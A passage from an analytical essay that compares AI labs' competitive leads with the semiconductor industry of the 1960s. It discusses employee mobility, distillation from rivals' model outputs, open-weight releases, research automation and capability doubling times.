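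A company outside the American group can still get close to the leaders in general performance despite having fewer resources. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios treats the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, but good results on general benchmarks don't contradict an estimate about cyber skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities, which is within Amodei's range. Moonshot's success doesn't support the precedent's explanation, because Moonshot doesn't recruit from the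 same people as the American labs.

### Know-how in code, data and weights

Much of a chip company's know-how was in the memory and manual skill of the people who ran its furnaces. An AI lab keeps more of its know-how in files, including training code, data, records of past experiments and model weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model with the necessary software and hardware.

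An honest employee who leaves an AI lab doesn't take its code or model weights. Nobody can memorise a large body of code, let alone billions of weights, so one person can take away only a small part of what makes the lab's system work. Some of what they remember will apply only to the old employer's software. In this respect, a departing AI researcher may be less useful to a rival than a semiconductor furnace engineer was.

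A researcher can remember the results of experiments and explain in a few sentences that one method worked, another failed after months of effort, and a third looked good only in small tests. If about 90 percent of a leading lab's research compute goes on work other than final training runs, those sentences could save a rival a great deal of money. The rival can also test the advice quickly, because it needs to change software rather than build a production line.

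Some skills are harder to put into words. Epoch AI describes researchers with a talent for "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes to a training run at once, trusting their intuition that the changes will work together. Most people would have to test each change separately. This tacit knowledge is much like that of Fairchild's engineers, and researchers take it with them when they leave.

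The enormous pay of some researchers is weak evidence that they have such a talent. Epoch argues that we should expect large differences in pay even if the best-paid people were only slightly better than everyone else. One reason is the size of the budgets. Making a $5 billion research programme 1 percent more productive is worth about $50 million a year. A lab could therefore pay a fortune for someone whose departure would barely reduce their old employer's lead.

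Some techniques also help large labs more than small ones. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. Suppose a large lab has ten times the compute of a small one, and a new technique makes the large lab's compute three times as productive but the small lab's only 1.3 times. Even if the small lab learns the technique by hiring someone who knows it, the gap in effective compute is about 23 to 1 (10 × 3 / 1.3), wider than before either lab used it.

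A departing employee is therefore probably worth more to a large rival than a chip engineer was in the 1960s, because the rival can test the employee's advice quickly and apply it to a huge budget. The same employee is worth less to a small start-up, the kind of company that gained most from job changes in Silicon Valley.

### Learning from a model's answers

Chip makers could take a competitor's product apart, but most users of a closed AI model can only send it questions and read its answers. They never see the weights or the training method. In this respect, an AI lab's lead should be easier to protect than a chip maker's.

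Owning a competitor's transistors did nothing to improve a semiconductor company's furnaces, but distillation lets an AI lab train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. The lab can then reproduce some of that model's abilities without understanding how the competitor produced them.

DeepSeek tested how well this works by training smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. On the AIME mathematics test, where R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 72.6 percent, one with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distillation also needs little text by the standards of AI training. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, are enough to distil R1.

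Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch thinks those exchanges may have come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside the companies involved can easily check how much MiniMax gained.

Epoch roughly estimates that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings look much larger on some benchmarks than on others, which suggests that distilled models partly learn the benchmarks themselves. Imitation alone also seems insufficient for reasoning across many kinds of task, so a lab still needs its own reinforcement learning for that. The leader can also limit copying by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers.

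According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading lab jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. This fits the history of reasoning models. In this account, rivals can quickly catch up without hiring the leader's staff, much as chip companies could in the 1960s by copying layouts.

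### Nobody has to share

Frontier labs face no pressure comparable to what made AT&T license its transistor technology or made chip companies accept second sources. Anthropic told investors that its ties with the cloud companies had attracted antitrust scrutiny, but scrutiny of an investment doesn't require a lab to teach anyone its methods.

Customers also have less reason to demand a second source. A business that uses one lab's model can usually switch to another lab's after some testing and rewriting, so it gets a second supplier without the labs learning anything from each other. The cloud companies that sell Claude are not second sources in the old sense, because they can sell access to a model without knowing how to train it.

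Voluntary sharing has filled some of the gap. DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, and Baidu, another Chinese company, then gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason. But companies can stop sharing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in July 2024 arguing that open models were the way forward, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to make its next model closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba has also shown signs of preferring closed releases.

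Research papers are a similarly uncertain source. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year afterwards and obtained more than six times as many patents. Patents disclose inventions, but papers are more likely to explain them in a way that lets others build on them. Many details of training a model may appear in neither.

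If labs publish less and release fewer open models, job changes will account for a larger share of the know-how that still spreads. Hiring would then matter more to each rival, but leads wouldn't necessarily be as short as they were in the semiconductor industry, where licences, lessons and second sources also helped to shorten them.

### When AI systems do the research

The comparison depends on departing employees knowing how the work gets done. They will know less about it if AI systems do more of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic also reported, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's software in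 May.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about once a month.

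Both companies measured their own progress using definitions they chose, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Both also want investors and customers to believe that their systems are useful for research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus makes automating its own research the core of its business plan and claims that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The figures support the view that automation is growing, but they are a poor basis for comparing labs or estimating how much know-how employees still have.

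If the trend is real, more of a lab's know-how will be in the systems that choose, run and record its experiments. A researcher who leaves loses access to those systems, and can tell a new employer what the old lab was trying to do but may never have learned in detail how it got the results. Automation could also widen a lead directly, because the company with the best model can use it to improve the next one before anyone else has access to it. In April 2026, Epoch thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

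Automation could also make departures more damaging to the old employer. When AI systems do the routine work, the remaining staff will mostly decide what to try, and each of them will know more about the lab's overall direction. A rival with its own automated researchers could act very quickly on a hint from such a person. In the earlier calculation, the rival waited 5.3 months for someone with the know-how and then needed six months to use it. If automation cut those six months to two, the lead would fall from 11.3 months to 7.3, and waiting for the right person would take up nearly three-quarters of it instead of about half, so a non-compete would matter more.

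Automation could make hiring a competitor's staff more or less useful, depending on whether the lab that hires them has comparable systems and enough chips to run them. It may well make hiring more effective among the largest labs, but a former insider's advice is likely to become less useful each year to a start-up with little compute.

### From months to capability

Even if leads in AI are as short as they were in chips, or shorter, the leader may be further ahead in what its product can do. The size of a lead depends on how much the technology improves in the meantime. If a lead lasts L months and capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

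2<sup>L/d</sup>.

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about once a year. At that rate a 12-month lead is a factor of 2. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that this length had recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate a 12-month lead is three doublings, or a factor of 8.

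| Length of lead | One doubling a year | One doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 |
| 24 months | 4 | 64 |

The leads measured so far are closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. British companies took about two years to match new American chips. Leads in AI are shorter on this comparison, but by much less when measured in doublings than in months. The open models' lag is a sixth of the British one in months and half of it in doublings (one instead of two).

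The factors depend on what is doubling. Doubling the number of components on a chip is a different kind of improvement from doubling the length of task a model can complete, and neither implies twice the profit or usefulness. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure models that can complete tasks longer than about 16 hours. On Epoch's capabilities index, which isn't measured in doublings, the same four-month lag is a gap of 8 points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (Epoch AI).

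The formula also measures only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two periods are equal only if the leader and follower improve at the same speed. Suppose the leader is ahead by a factor of 8 and doubles its capability every four months, while the follower has less compute and takes six months to double. The leader was at the follower's level 12 months ago, but the follower will need 18 months to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader will be ahead by a factor of more than 20.
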